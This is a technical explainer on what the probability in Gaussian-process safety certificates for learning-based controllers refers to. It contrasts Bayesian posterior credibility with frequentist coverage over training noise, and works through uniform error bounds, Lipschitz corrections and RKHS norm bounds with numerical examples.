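# What the probability in a Gaussian-process safety certificate is a probability over

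## What a Gaussian-process safety certificate states

A Gaussian-process safety certificate is a mathematical guarantee for a controller that has learned part of a machine's behaviour from data. The guarantee is usually that the machine stays within its limits with probability at least 95 percent. The machine may be a drone, a racing car or a robot arm, and the limits may be walls, lane edges or the largest torque a motor can deliver. Engineers want this guarantee because every learned model contains errors, which can lead the controller to crash the machine. They often use Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, because it supplies an error estimate with every prediction.

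Authors in this field differ on what the probability in a safety certificate is over. Some treat the machine's unknown behaviour as a random draw, while others treat it as fixed and ask how often noisy data would cause the learning method to err. The same error band can hold with 95 percent probability under one reading and with much lower probability under the other.

### The system and the learned model

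Most certificates concern a system that moves in discrete time steps. At step t it has a state x_t (positions and speeds, say), the controller applies an input u_t, and the next state follows from a rule. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the rule as

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t) + w_t

The term h is the part of the dynamics that engineers already know, typically from physics, g is the unknown error of that model, and w_t is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a pendulum that has to stay upright, where h is a linear approximation with too little mass and no friction. The error g therefore includes the effects of the missing mass, the friction and the nonlinearity that h ignores. The motor is too weak to stop the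 pendulum from falling once it tilts beyond a certain angle.

To learn g, the engineer records states, inputs and the states that followed, and subtracts the prediction of h from each following state. Each record gives a value y_i = g(z_i) + noise, where z denotes the pair (x, u), and the task is ordinary curve fitting.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user picks one as the prior, before seeing data, by choosing a mean function (usually zero) and a kernel k(z, z'), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(z, z') = a · exp(−‖z − z'‖² / 2ℓ²). The constant a sets how large the values of g tend to be, and the length ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must lie before their values have little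 to do with each other. The user also assumes a variance λ for the noise in the records. After n records the distribution, now called the posterior, is again a Gaussian process, with mean and variance

μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(z)

The vector y holds the recorded values, k_n(z) holds the covariances between z and the recorded inputs, K_n holds the covariances among the recorded inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded values. The standard deviation σ_n(z) is small near the data and returns to its prior value far from them. The second formula does not contain y, so once the user has fixed the kernel and λ, the width of the error estimate depends only on where the measurements lie, and even a very surprising measurement does not widen it. In practice, users often fit the kernel's constants to the same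 data, which gives the recorded values an indirect influence on the width. When the unknown function has several components, users usually fit a separate Gaussian process to each.

The band is then

μ_n(z) ± β · σ_n(z)

where β is the confidence multiplier; some authors write √β for the same number. At a single input chosen in advance, the posterior puts 95 percent of its probability inside the band with β = 1.96. A certificate needs more than that, because nobody can name in advance the inputs that the machine will visit. It needs a uniform error bound, a band that contains the unknown function at every input of a region at once. Berkenkamp goes further still and calls a model well-calibrated when, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains the function at every input and after every update of the data. The failure level δ is 0.05 for a 95 percent claim.

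### From the band to safety

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, describe the reasoning that nearly all these certificates share. Collect every function that fits inside the band. Design a controller that works for each of them. If the true function is one of them, the controller works on the real machine. Call E the event that the band contains the truth everywhere. Then E implies safety, so

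P(safe) ≥ P(E) ≥ 1 − δ

The band is the only probabilistic part of the certificate. Safety follows deductively from E, so the safety claim has the same probability as the band.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) gives a simple example. In its control experiment, a quantity that depended on an unknown function had to stay above a limit. The controller calculated this quantity using the lower edge of the band (δ = 0.001) in place of the function, and accepted only inputs that kept it above the limit. Those inputs also meet the limit under the true function, provided it lies within the band.

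To certify a plan of several steps, the method of Koller and colleagues starts from the current state and computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state for every function in the band, then does the same for each later state. It accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last one lies in a region where a backup controller can hold the system indefinitely. When no new plan passes the test, the machine carries out the rest of the old plan and then hands over to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that the system is then "δ-safe", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it respects its limits at every time step. This is the same δ as the band's, because a band that holds everywhere also holds along any path. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply the same reasoning to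 systems with disturbances. They require each plan to respect the limits for every function in the band and every disturbance up to a known size, and they also obtain safety at all times with probability 1 − δ.

When the unknown function has several components, the overall probability depends on the δ used for each one. In *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators* (2025), the guarantee that a robot arm's tracking error dies out holds with the probability that the error bound is correct. Each of N components has its own Gaussian process, and under an independence assumption the overall probability is (1 − δ)^N, or about 73.5 percent for six components at δ = 0.05. Prajapat and colleagues instead divide δ among the components, so six components get about 0.0083 each and the overall probability stays at 95 percent even if the components are not independent.

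The deduction runs in one direction only. If E fails, safety may still hold, because

P(accident) = P(band fails) × P(accident, given that the band fails) ≤ δ

and the last factor is often well below one. The true function may leave the band at an input that the machine never visits. It may leave on the harmless side, so that the car brakes a little better than the worst candidate. Or the excursion may be smaller than the slack that the controller's other approximations have added. Berkenkamp's stability test has slack of this kind. It checks a stricter condition than stability needs on a grid of states, and then uses a limit on how fast the function can change to cover the gaps between them. So δ is a ceiling on the accident rate and says little about the rate itself.

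Several assumptions in the argument have no probability attached. Koller and colleagues assume that the backup controller exists and keeps the system in its region. Prajapat and colleagues assume a known limit on the size of the disturbances. If such an assumption is false, the machine can crash even when the band is correct, and the 95 percent figure does not account for that risk.

### What may be random

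Four quantities can play the random part in these statements.

The probability can be over the unknown function g, which the Bayesian treatment models as a draw from the prior. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) are unusually explicit about this in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. They give the system a random parameter vector and state that the probability in their bound on the model error is taken over that vector. Fiedler and colleagues instead treat the function as deterministic but unknown. Berkenkamp remarks that under this view an adversary could have chosen the function, provided its complexity stays below an assumed limit.

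The training noise is also random, so anyone who repeated the data collection on the same machine would record slightly different numbers and get a band in a slightly different place. Some but not all of those bands would contain the true function.

Deployment noise acts while the certified controller runs. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, calls a controller ε-safe if the state stays in the safe set throughout a run with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is over the disturbances and sensor errors during that run.

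The last candidate is the algorithm's own sampling. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws a number of functions from the prior before the first trial and tests each proposed controller against all of them. The proof requires at least one draw to be close to the true function everywhere, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if there are enough draws. An unlucky random seed can therefore invalidate the certificate even when the data are good. The band has its own failure probability of up to δ, so the overall guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Setting δ to 0.05 gives a 90 percent guarantee, and a 95 percent guarantee needs δ = 0.025.

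Similar-looking levels can therefore cover quite different things:

| Certificate | Stated level | Random quantities that the level covers | Treatment of deployment noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and colleagues | 1 − δ, all time steps together | training noise | absent from the system model |
| Prajapat and colleagues | 1 − δ, all time steps together | training noise | worst case within a known size |
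| Vignola and colleagues | 1 − 2δ, all trials together | training noise and the algorithm's draws | averaged into an expected cost |
| Goodall | 1 − ε for a run, with a separate 1 − δ for the learned model | disturbances and sensor errors during the run | inside the level |
| Wabersich and colleagues | a chosen level for each time step | unknown parameter and disturbances together | inside the level |

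### Where the training noise comes from

The phrase "training noise" suggests a poor sensor. In a dynamics model it usually means something else. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review of the field, set out the common case, in which the controller can read the state exactly. Rearranging the system equation gives

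y_t = x_{t+1} − h(x_t, u_t) = g(x_t, u_t) + w_t

The noise in the record is w_t, the disturbance that acted on the system at the moment of recording. If the unknown part affects only some of the state's coordinates, which the review also allows, the noise is the corresponding projection of w_t. For a drone, the training noise is the gusts that blew during the test flights, which caused lasting errors in the learned model. The deployment noise comes from the same weather, but it consists of the gusts that will push the drone during the certified flight.

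When a controller keeps learning while it runs, deployment noise becomes training noise. Prajapat and colleagues add the transitions recorded under the current plan to the data before they compute the next plan, so a gust is deployment noise when it strikes and training noise once it is in the data set.

Control theorists often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the environment. This distinction is useful, but it does not settle what a certificate's probability is over. For example, a past gust of wind is aleatoric, but the error it leaves in the model is epistemic. Berkenkamp learns the confidence band from a system with disturbances but, to simplify the notation, analyses safety with the disturbances set to zero.

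Sensor errors enter the training data in some set-ups. Goodall's model learns from differences between successive noisy readings of the state, so each training value contains the errors of two readings as well as the effect of the disturbance.

### Credibility and coverage

"95 percent" can mean either posterior credibility or frequentist coverage. Posterior credibility is the probability that a statement about the unknown function is true, given the observed data, under the prior and the noise model. Frequentist coverage is the fraction of repeated data sets, all generated from one fixed unknown function, for which the computed band contains that function.

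An example with a single unknown number shows how far apart they can be. Let θ be the number, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. One measurement y = θ + e is available, and the noise e is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. This is Gaussian-process regression at one input, with k = 1 and λ = 1. The formulas above give

posterior mean = 1 · (1 + 1)⁻¹ · y = y/2

posterior variance = 1 − 1 · (1 + 1)⁻¹ · 1 = 1/2

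The posterior standard deviation is 0.707, and 1.96 times that is 1.386, so the 95 percent credible interval is y/2 ± 1.386. Its credibility is exactly 95 percent for every y.

For the coverage, hold θ fixed and let the noise vary. The centre of the interval misses θ by

y/2 − θ = (θ + e)/2 − θ = (e − θ)/2

The interval contains θ when this error is at most 1.386 in size, that is, when e lies between θ − 2.772 and θ + 2.772. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

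coverage(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772)

| True value θ | Coverage of the 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 percent |
| 1 | 96 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent |
| 3 | 41 percent |

Coverage falls because the prior pulls the estimate halfway towards zero. Suppose θ is 3 and the measurement has no noise, so y = 3. The interval is then 1.5 ± 1.386, which ends at 2.886, below θ. The interval contains θ only if the noise is at least 0.228, which happens 41 percent of the time.

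If θ also varies according to the prior, the difference e − θ is normal with variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The limit of 2.772 is 1.96 standard deviations, so the average coverage over the prior is 95 percent. The surplus near θ = 0 cancels the shortfall at 2 and 3 because large values are rare under the prior, with only a 0.3 percent probability that θ is beyond 3 in either direction.

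Whether that is reassuring depends on what the prior describes. If a manufacturer's machines vary like draws from the prior, 95 percent is the correct long-run coverage for the fleet. But if the owner of one machine with θ = 3 kept repeating the data collection, 59 percent of the intervals would be wrong. A limit on θ would protect individual owners, because coverage for a single machine stays at or above 95 percent when |θ| is at most about 1.13. Frequentist certificates rely on this kind of assumption, an upper limit on the complexity of the unknown function.

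Without the prior, the interval is y ± 1.96, which contains θ in 95 percent of repetitions for every value of θ. It is 41 percent wider than the interval that uses the prior, and its credibility depends on y. Under the same prior, the credibility is 99.4 percent if y is 0 and about 48 percent if y is 4.

The distinction can be hard to see in published formulas. Scampicchio and colleagues write the uniform bounds from research on bandit problems (a class of sequential decision problems) as probabilities under the posterior, given the data. Fiedler and colleagues build on bounds from the same literature, but stress that the probability is over the noise and that the function is "just some deterministic function". The inequality looks almost the same in both papers. In the one-number example, reading a 95 percent posterior probability as a probability over the noise would mean claiming 95 percent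 coverage when the true coverage is 41 percent.

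## Probability over functions drawn from the prior

The Bayesian certificate assumes that g is a random draw from the Gaussian-process prior and that the noise in the records is independent and normal with variance λ. The 95 percent is then posterior credibility. Recent work on robots still assumes a random draw. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), which deals with controllers with dozens to thousands of parameters, treats the unknown safety measure as a sample from a Gaussian process with a given kernel.

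### From one input to a grid

The route to a uniform error bound starts at a single input, where the posterior is normal. A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, combine this inequality with the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For M inputs this gives

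P(g leaves the band at one or more of the M inputs) ≤ M · exp(−β²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for β gives the multiplier:

β = √(2 log(M/δ))

The logarithm is the natural one. (Srinivas and colleagues also divide δ among successive rounds of data collection, which a data set of fixed size does not need.)

On the interval from 0 to 1, a grid point every 0.001 gives M = 1,001 inputs. With δ = 0.05, β = √(2 log 20,020), or about 4.45, compared with 1.96 for a single input. A small part of the increase comes from the exponential inequality, which is slightly loose; exact normal probabilities would give 4.06. The rest comes from covering 1,001 inputs instead of one.

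The union bound is too conservative here because it ignores correlation. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ = 0.2, the prior correlation between neighbouring grid points is 0.99999, so a function that stays inside the band at one point almost certainly stays inside it at the next. The true probability of a failure somewhere on the grid is therefore far below 5 percent.

### Between the grid points

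A band that holds at every grid point may still fail between them. *Accuracy of Uniform Inference on Fine Grid Points* (2025) examines the same problem for frequentist bands calibrated by simulation on a finite grid. Such bands can cover the whole function much less often than their nominal level, and this shortfall can grow with the sample size if the number of grid points stays fixed.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, close the gaps with Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes a Lipschitz continuous kernel and a constant L_g for the unknown function. For any distance τ, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every z in the region,

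|g(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β σ_n(z) + c

β = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ))

c = (L_g + L_μ) τ + β ω(τ)

M(τ) is the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the region. L_μ is a Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean, and ω(τ) is an upper limit on how much the posterior standard deviation can change over a distance τ.

The proof uses a grid with a point at the centre of each ball. By the union bound, the band with multiplier β holds at all the centres with probability at least 1 − δ. Given that event, the rest of the proof is deterministic. Any other input z is within distance τ of some centre z'. Between z and z', g changes by at most L_g τ and the mean by at most L_μ τ. The error at z' is at most β σ_n(z'), which is no more than β(σ_n(z) + ω(τ)). Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

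The user can calculate nearly all of these quantities. For a cube with edge r in d dimensions, M(τ) is at most (1 + r/τ)^d. With L_k for the Lipschitz constant of the kernel, Lederer and colleagues show that

L_μ ≤ L_k √n · ‖(K_n + λI)⁻¹ y‖

ω(τ) ≤ √( 2τ L_k (1 + n ‖(K_n + λI)⁻¹‖ · max k) )

Nobody has to build the grid or evaluate anything on it, so τ can be as small as the user likes. It often has to be very small. Suppose the kernel in the example has variance 1 and ℓ = 0.2, and there are ten records with λ = 0.01. Bounding ‖(K_n + λI)⁻¹‖ by 1/λ gives these values:

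| Grid constant τ | Multiplier β | Term β ω(τ) in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.45 | 11 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.54 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.83 | 0.0006 |

The prior standard deviation is 1, so a correction of 11 makes the band useless. At τ = 10⁻⁸, the value Lederer and colleagues use in simulations, the correction is minor, and the multiplier rises by less than half because it depends on τ only through a logarithm. Much of the large correction at τ = 0.001 comes from the general formula for ω. Posterior covariance never exceeds prior covariance, so σ_n can change between z and z' by at most √(k(z, z) + k(z', z') − 2k(z, z')). For this kernel, that bound is about 0.005, and using it reduces the term from 11 to 0.02.

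Raising the dimension d increases the multiplier more than refining the grid does, because log M(τ) grows in proportion to d. Lederer and colleagues also simulate a two-joint robot arm whose state has four coordinates, each between −π and π. With their τ of 10⁻⁸ and δ of 0.01, the formula gives a multiplier of about 13. On a thousand-dimensional unit cube, the multiplier would be about 118 even with a coarser τ of 0.001.

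### A slope limit from the prior

The kernel and the data supply every quantity in the theorem except the constant L_g. Engineers can sometimes get L_g from a simple physical model. Strictly speaking, a fixed limit on the slope does not fit the rest of the argument, since a Gaussian-process prior gives some probability to slopes beyond any limit. Lederer and colleagues offer a probabilistic Lipschitz constant as an alternative consistent with the prior.

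The derivative of a draw from a smooth Gaussian process is itself a draw from another Gaussian process, whose kernel follows from k by differentiation. The largest slope is therefore the maximum of a Gaussian process, a well-studied quantity. The proof first bounds the expected maximum and then applies the Borell-TIS inequality, which limits the probability that the maximum far exceeds its expectation. In one dimension the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ_L,

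L_g = s √(2 log(2/δ_L)) + 12√6 · max(s, √(r L'))

is a valid Lipschitz constant. Here s is the largest prior standard deviation of the slope, r is the length of the region and L' is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative's kernel. In the running example s is 5 and L' is about 173, so δ_L = 0.025 gives L_g ≈ 400, or eighty standard deviations of the slope. Lederer and colleagues found their constant to be 10 to 100 times too large in a simulation. The excess does little harm, because L_g enters the band only after multiplication by τ.

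The slope limit takes up part of the allowed failure probability. The band may fail because g leaves it at a grid point or because g is steeper than L_g, and by the union bound the total failure probability is at most δ + δ_L. Lederer and colleagues set both to 0.01, so their guarantee holds with probability at least 98 percent. Splitting a total of 0.05 equally between δ and δ_L, instead of assigning it all to δ, would raise the multiplier at τ = 0.001 from 4.45 to 4.60.

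δ limits a posterior probability, given the recorded data, whereas δ_L limits a prior probability, before any data exist. Their sum bounds the failure rate averaged over all the functions and data sets that the prior could generate, but it does not strictly bound the posterior probability of failure for the recorded data set. A prior probability of 0.025 allows a posterior probability above 25 percent in up to one data set in ten. The slack in the constant makes that unlikely in practice, but a certificate that claims a purely posterior probability should take L_g from physics or compute its posterior probability.

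This route does not work for rough kernels. Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the draws are, and the squared-exponential kernel is their limit as ν grows. Srinivas and colleagues, who also need to limit slopes when the region is continuous, note that the squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν above 2 satisfy their condition. The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 does not, because its draws lack a derivative at almost every point.

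### The case for the prior

Posterior credibility is conditional on the one data set that an engineer has before flying a drone, whereas frequentist coverage averages over flights that never took place. Credibility also remains valid when the choice of inputs depends on the data. Once the recorded values are given, the inputs that a deterministic rule chose from them are fixed, so the posterior formulas still apply, a fact that Srinivas and colleagues use in their proof.

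A second advantage is that the user can compute the band. Frequentist bounds usually need a norm bound B, an upper limit on the unknown function's complexity in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive such a limit from typical engineering knowledge. The prior is easier to connect to physics. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, propose choosing the kernel's constants under the constraint that the prior allows the extreme values and slopes an engineer considers plausible.

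They also argue that the prior admits many more functions than the RKHS. Functions in both are sums Σ c_i φ_i of the same basis functions φ_i, and the kernel supplies a positive weight v_i for each. The squared RKHS norm is Σ c_i²/v_i. In a draw from the prior, c_i is normal with variance v_i, so each term of that sum has mean 1 and the infinite sum diverges with probability one. The draw then has infinite norm and lies outside the RKHS. The posterior mean lies inside the RKHS, as Scampicchio and colleagues point out, so the prediction is always smoother than the function it estimates.

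This argument is weaker than it looks. For the squared-exponential kernel, Lederer and colleagues equate the space of draws with the continuous functions, whereas the RKHS contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth. Srinivas and colleagues note, however, that draws from this kernel are infinitely differentiable with probability one. The two statements agree only if "space of draws" means the functions that draws can approximate. Draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including one with a kink, but they have no kinks themselves. The prior also assigns probability zero to the whole RKHS, so a Bayesian certificate guarantees nothing about any particular function in it. A frequentist certificate covers every RKHS function within its norm bound but does not cover draws from the prior. As Srinivas and colleagues note, neither result is a special case of the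 other.

### A plant is not a draw

A real robot arm's dynamics depend on its particular masses and bearings, not on a random draw from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. In the first simulation by Lederer and colleagues, the unknown function is 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), and in the second it follows from the mechanics of a two-joint arm. The safety bounds held in both simulations and were conservative in the first. Because both functions were fixed in advance, these results are mild evidence about coverage for two smooth functions and cannot test a claim about functions drawn from the prior.

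A Bayesian can reply that the prior describes what the engineer knows and doesn't imply that a factory draws functions at random. The 95 percent is then correct for anyone who holds that prior. An engineer with a different kernel will compute a different number from the same data, and a regulator has no obvious reason to adopt either. The regulator can instead ask for frequentist coverage, which fell to 41 percent in the one-number example. Statisticians have worked out when coverage for whole functions is high and when it falls to zero.

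### When credible sets cover a fixed function

Most of this theory concerns a simplified model in which the function is a sum of basis functions of increasing frequency, with coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and the observer sees each coefficient with independent normal noise of variance 1/n. Here n corresponds to the sample size. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, use a prior under which θ_i is normal with mean 0 and variance i^(−1−2α), so a larger α means smoother draws. The credible set is the ball around the posterior mean that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability. It limits the total squared error, not the error at the worst input, so the results are only a guide for uniform bands.

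Szabó and colleagues summarise earlier work that settled the case of a fixed α. Credible sets usually cover the true function well if the prior is rougher than that function, but coverage can tend to zero if the prior is smoother. This happens because the prior pulls infinitely many coefficients towards zero, as it did the single number in the one-number example. The posterior mean shrinks θ_i by the factor n/(n + i^(1+2α)), which removes most of the signal beyond frequency I = n^(1/(1+2α)). The squared radius of the ball is of order I^(−2α). If the true squared coefficients shrink like i^(−1−2b) with b smaller than α, the lost signal contributes a squared error of order I^(−2b). The ratio of squared error to squared radius then grows like I^(2(α−b)), so coverage gets worse with more data because the ball shrinks faster than the error.

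A deliberately rough prior avoids this but gives less accurate estimates, and nobody knows the true smoothness in advance. Users therefore often fit α to the data by maximising the likelihood. Szabó and colleagues prove that the credible sets then miss some functions, with coverage tending to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes. These functions, which they call "inconvenient truths", have long runs of zero coefficients. At a given noise level, the data resolve coefficients only up to some frequency. If that frequency falls at the end of a run of zeros, the fit overestimates the function's smoothness and the credible ball is too small. A mechanical analogue would be a gearbox that looks smooth at the scale the data resolve but has a fine ripple from its teeth.

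The positive result excludes such surprises with a "polished tail" condition. For fixed constants L₀, N₀ and ρ, it requires

Σ_{i ≥ N} θ_i² ≤ L₀ · Σ_{i = N}^{ρN} θ_i² for every N ≥ N₀

Under this condition, the energy at all frequencies above N is at most a fixed multiple of the energy in the next block, so the part of the function visible in the data is a fair guide to the rest. If the user enlarges the credible ball's radius by a large enough constant factor, its coverage tends to one for all functions that meet the condition with the same constants. Szabó and colleagues also show that a draw from any of their priors satisfies the condition with probability one, for some N₀, so someone who believes the prior has already accepted the condition. However, the theorem does not give 95 percent coverage. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian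 credible sets"*, stresses that the coverage is not exact, unlike in standard models with finitely many parameters, where credible and confidence sets agree as the data grow.

Coverage is worse for the squared-exponential kernel, the usual choice in control. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szabó, 2019) studies a close approximation to this kernel, with prior variances that fall exponentially with frequency and a scale parameter fitted to the data. In that setting, coverage tends to zero for every function whose squared coefficients stay between two multiples of i^(−1−2b), even if the user enlarges the ball by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). Ordinary functions can have coefficients that shrink at a polynomial rate of this kind, as a force with a kink does.

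Coverage tends to one for analytic-type functions, whose coefficients fall exponentially, if the user enlarges the ball by a constant. For rougher functions, Hadji and Szabó prove that either of two changes can restore coverage. Under the polished tail condition, the user can enlarge the ball by a multiple of log n. For the functions in the negative theorem, the user can multiply the fitted scale parameter by log n, which makes the prior rougher, and also enlarge the ball by a constant.

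They then simulated ordinary regression with the squared-exponential kernel, using a function with coefficients i^(−3/2) cos(i) and repeating the experiment 100 times. With 1,000 records, the 95 percent intervals at three inputs performed as follows:

| Method | Coverage at 0.25 | Coverage at 0.3188, the function's peak | Coverage at 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 57 percent | 0 percent | 97 percent | 0.18 |
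| Intervals widened by log n | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 1.25 |
| Scale parameter multiplied by log n | 97 percent | 50 percent | 98 percent | 0.43 |

The standard method's coverage at 0.25 was 84 percent with 100 records and fell as the data grew. At the peak, where a controller that must respect a maximum force would most need the band, the method's coverage was never above 1 percent.

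The larger multiplier of a uniform bound gives some protection. A multiplier of 4.45 makes a band 2.3 times as wide as these intervals, whereas the log n repair makes them 6.9 times as wide at this sample size. In their convergence proof, Lederer and colleagues use a finer grid as data accumulate, which makes the multiplier grow like √(log n). This growth is just fast enough that the negative theorem of Hadji and Szabó does not apply, but their positive theorem requires faster growth, so the theory does not settle whether such a band covers rough functions.

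Newer papers also prove favorable coverage results under similar conditions. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) proves that, for recovering an unknown function in a differential equation, the coverage of Gaussian-prior credible sets tends to one if the prior's smoothness stays below a stated limit. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gets closer to the nominal level for a simpler target, the integral of an unknown function. As data accumulate, its credible intervals reach at least their nominal coverage on evenly spread fixed inputs and exactly that coverage on random inputs. This holds for both Matérn weights and Gaussian weights, which correspond to the squared-exponential kernel, if the tuning keeps the bias small relative to the posterior spread. However, an integral averages out local errors like the one at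 the peak in the simulation, while a controller depends on the function's value at each state it visits.

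## Probability over training noise for one fixed function

The frequentist certificate treats the unknown function g as fixed and only the training noise as random. Its claim concerns every function whose norm, a measure of complexity, is at most a limit B:

for every g with ‖g‖ ≤ B, P( |g(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β σ_n(z) for all z ) ≥ 1 − δ

An adversary may choose g, as long as its norm is at most B and the choice is made before the noise is drawn. The band still uses the Gaussian-process formulas for μ_n and σ_n, but the claim does not require g to be a draw from the prior. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, say they use the prior and the normal noise model only to help design their algorithm.

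### Functions built from the kernel

The norm comes from the kernel's RKHS, a space of functions that the kernel generates. Fixing one argument of the kernel at an input z_i leaves a function k(·, z_i) of the other argument. For the squared-exponential kernel this is a bell-shaped bump centred at z_i. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such bumps,

f = c₁ k(·, z₁) + … + c_m k(·, z_m)

together with the limits of sequences of sums that converge in the norm. The squared norm of a sum is

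‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j)

The norm penalises rapid change as well as size. For example, suppose the kernel has variance 1 and ℓ = 0.2, and f is a weighted sum of two kernel bumps centred at 0.4 and 0.6. The kernel value between the centres is 0.607. For f to equal 1 at both centres, both weights must be 0.622, so the squared norm is 0.622² · (2 + 2 · 0.607) = 1.24 and the norm is 1.12. For f to equal 1 at one centre and −1 at the other, the weights must be 2.54 and −2.54, so the squared norm is 2.54² · (2 − 2 · 0.607) = 5.08 and the norm is 2.25. No other function in the space takes those two values with a smaller norm. A swing from 1 to −1 needs a norm of at least 4.1 over a distance of 0.1, and at least 8.1 over 0.05.

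The RKHS has an inner product with the "reproducing property" f(z) = ⟨f, k(·, z)⟩, which means that the inner product of f with the bump at z is the value of f at z. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(z, z)

|f(z) − f(z')| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(z, z) + k(z', z') − 2k(z, z') )

With this kernel, a function with norm at most B has absolute value at most B and slope at most 5B everywhere. The norm bound therefore implies a slope limit, which the Bayesian route needed separately. The one-number example has a single input with k = 1, so the function is the number θ and its norm is |θ|.

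### The error as bias plus noise

The recorded values are y = g_n + ε, where g_n holds the true values of g at the recorded inputs and ε holds the noise. The posterior mean is a weighted sum wᵀy with weights w = (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(z), so the error has two parts:

g(z) − μ_n(z) = [ g(z) − wᵀg_n ] − wᵀε

The bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if the records had no noise. By the reproducing property, it equals the inner product of g with the function h = k(·, z) − Σ w_i k(·, z_i). Cauchy–Schwarz limits it to ‖g‖ · ‖h‖, and the norm formula gives

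‖h‖² = k(z, z) − 2wᵀk_n(z) + wᵀK_n w = σ_n²(z) − λ‖w‖²

The bias is therefore at most B σ_n(z). This step uses no probability, so it gives the posterior standard deviation a meaning that does not depend on the prior. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that with noise-free data, this standard deviation is exactly the worst error that any function of norm 1 can cause.

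For the noise part, Chowdhury and Gopalan use Cauchy–Schwarz again to show that

|wᵀε| ≤ σ_n(z) · √(S/λ), with S = εᵀ K_n (K_n + λI)⁻¹ ε

S does not depend on z, so a single bound on S controls the noise at every input at once. The proof therefore needs no grid or union bound over inputs.

The limit on S requires an assumption about the tails of the noise. Noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R if the mean of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s. Normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation R qualifies, and so does any noise with mean zero that stays between −R and R. For independent noise of this kind and any fixed vector v, the quantity exp(vᵀε/R − ‖v‖²/2) has mean at most 1. Averaging it over normally distributed vectors v with covariance K_n/λ keeps the mean at or below 1, and the integral works out to

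det(I + K_n/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( S / 2R² )

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ R² · ( log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) )

The vectors v behave like values of a random function from a Gaussian process, but the argument uses them only for averaging, and they carry no information about g. Chowdhury and Gopalan extend the argument to inputs chosen in response to earlier data and to all data sizes at once.

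If the user fixes the inputs in advance, S depends only on the noise. Then, whenever S is within its limit, the method would give a correct band for every function of norm at most B.

### The multiplier and what each symbol costs

Adding the two parts gives the confidence multiplier:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) )

The norm bound B adds to the multiplier one for one, and choosing it is the hardest practical problem with the formula. Lowering the failure level δ raises the multiplier only slowly, because δ enters through a logarithm under a square root. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues with 50 records and a squared-exponential kernel, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised the average multiplier from 6.95 to 8.19.

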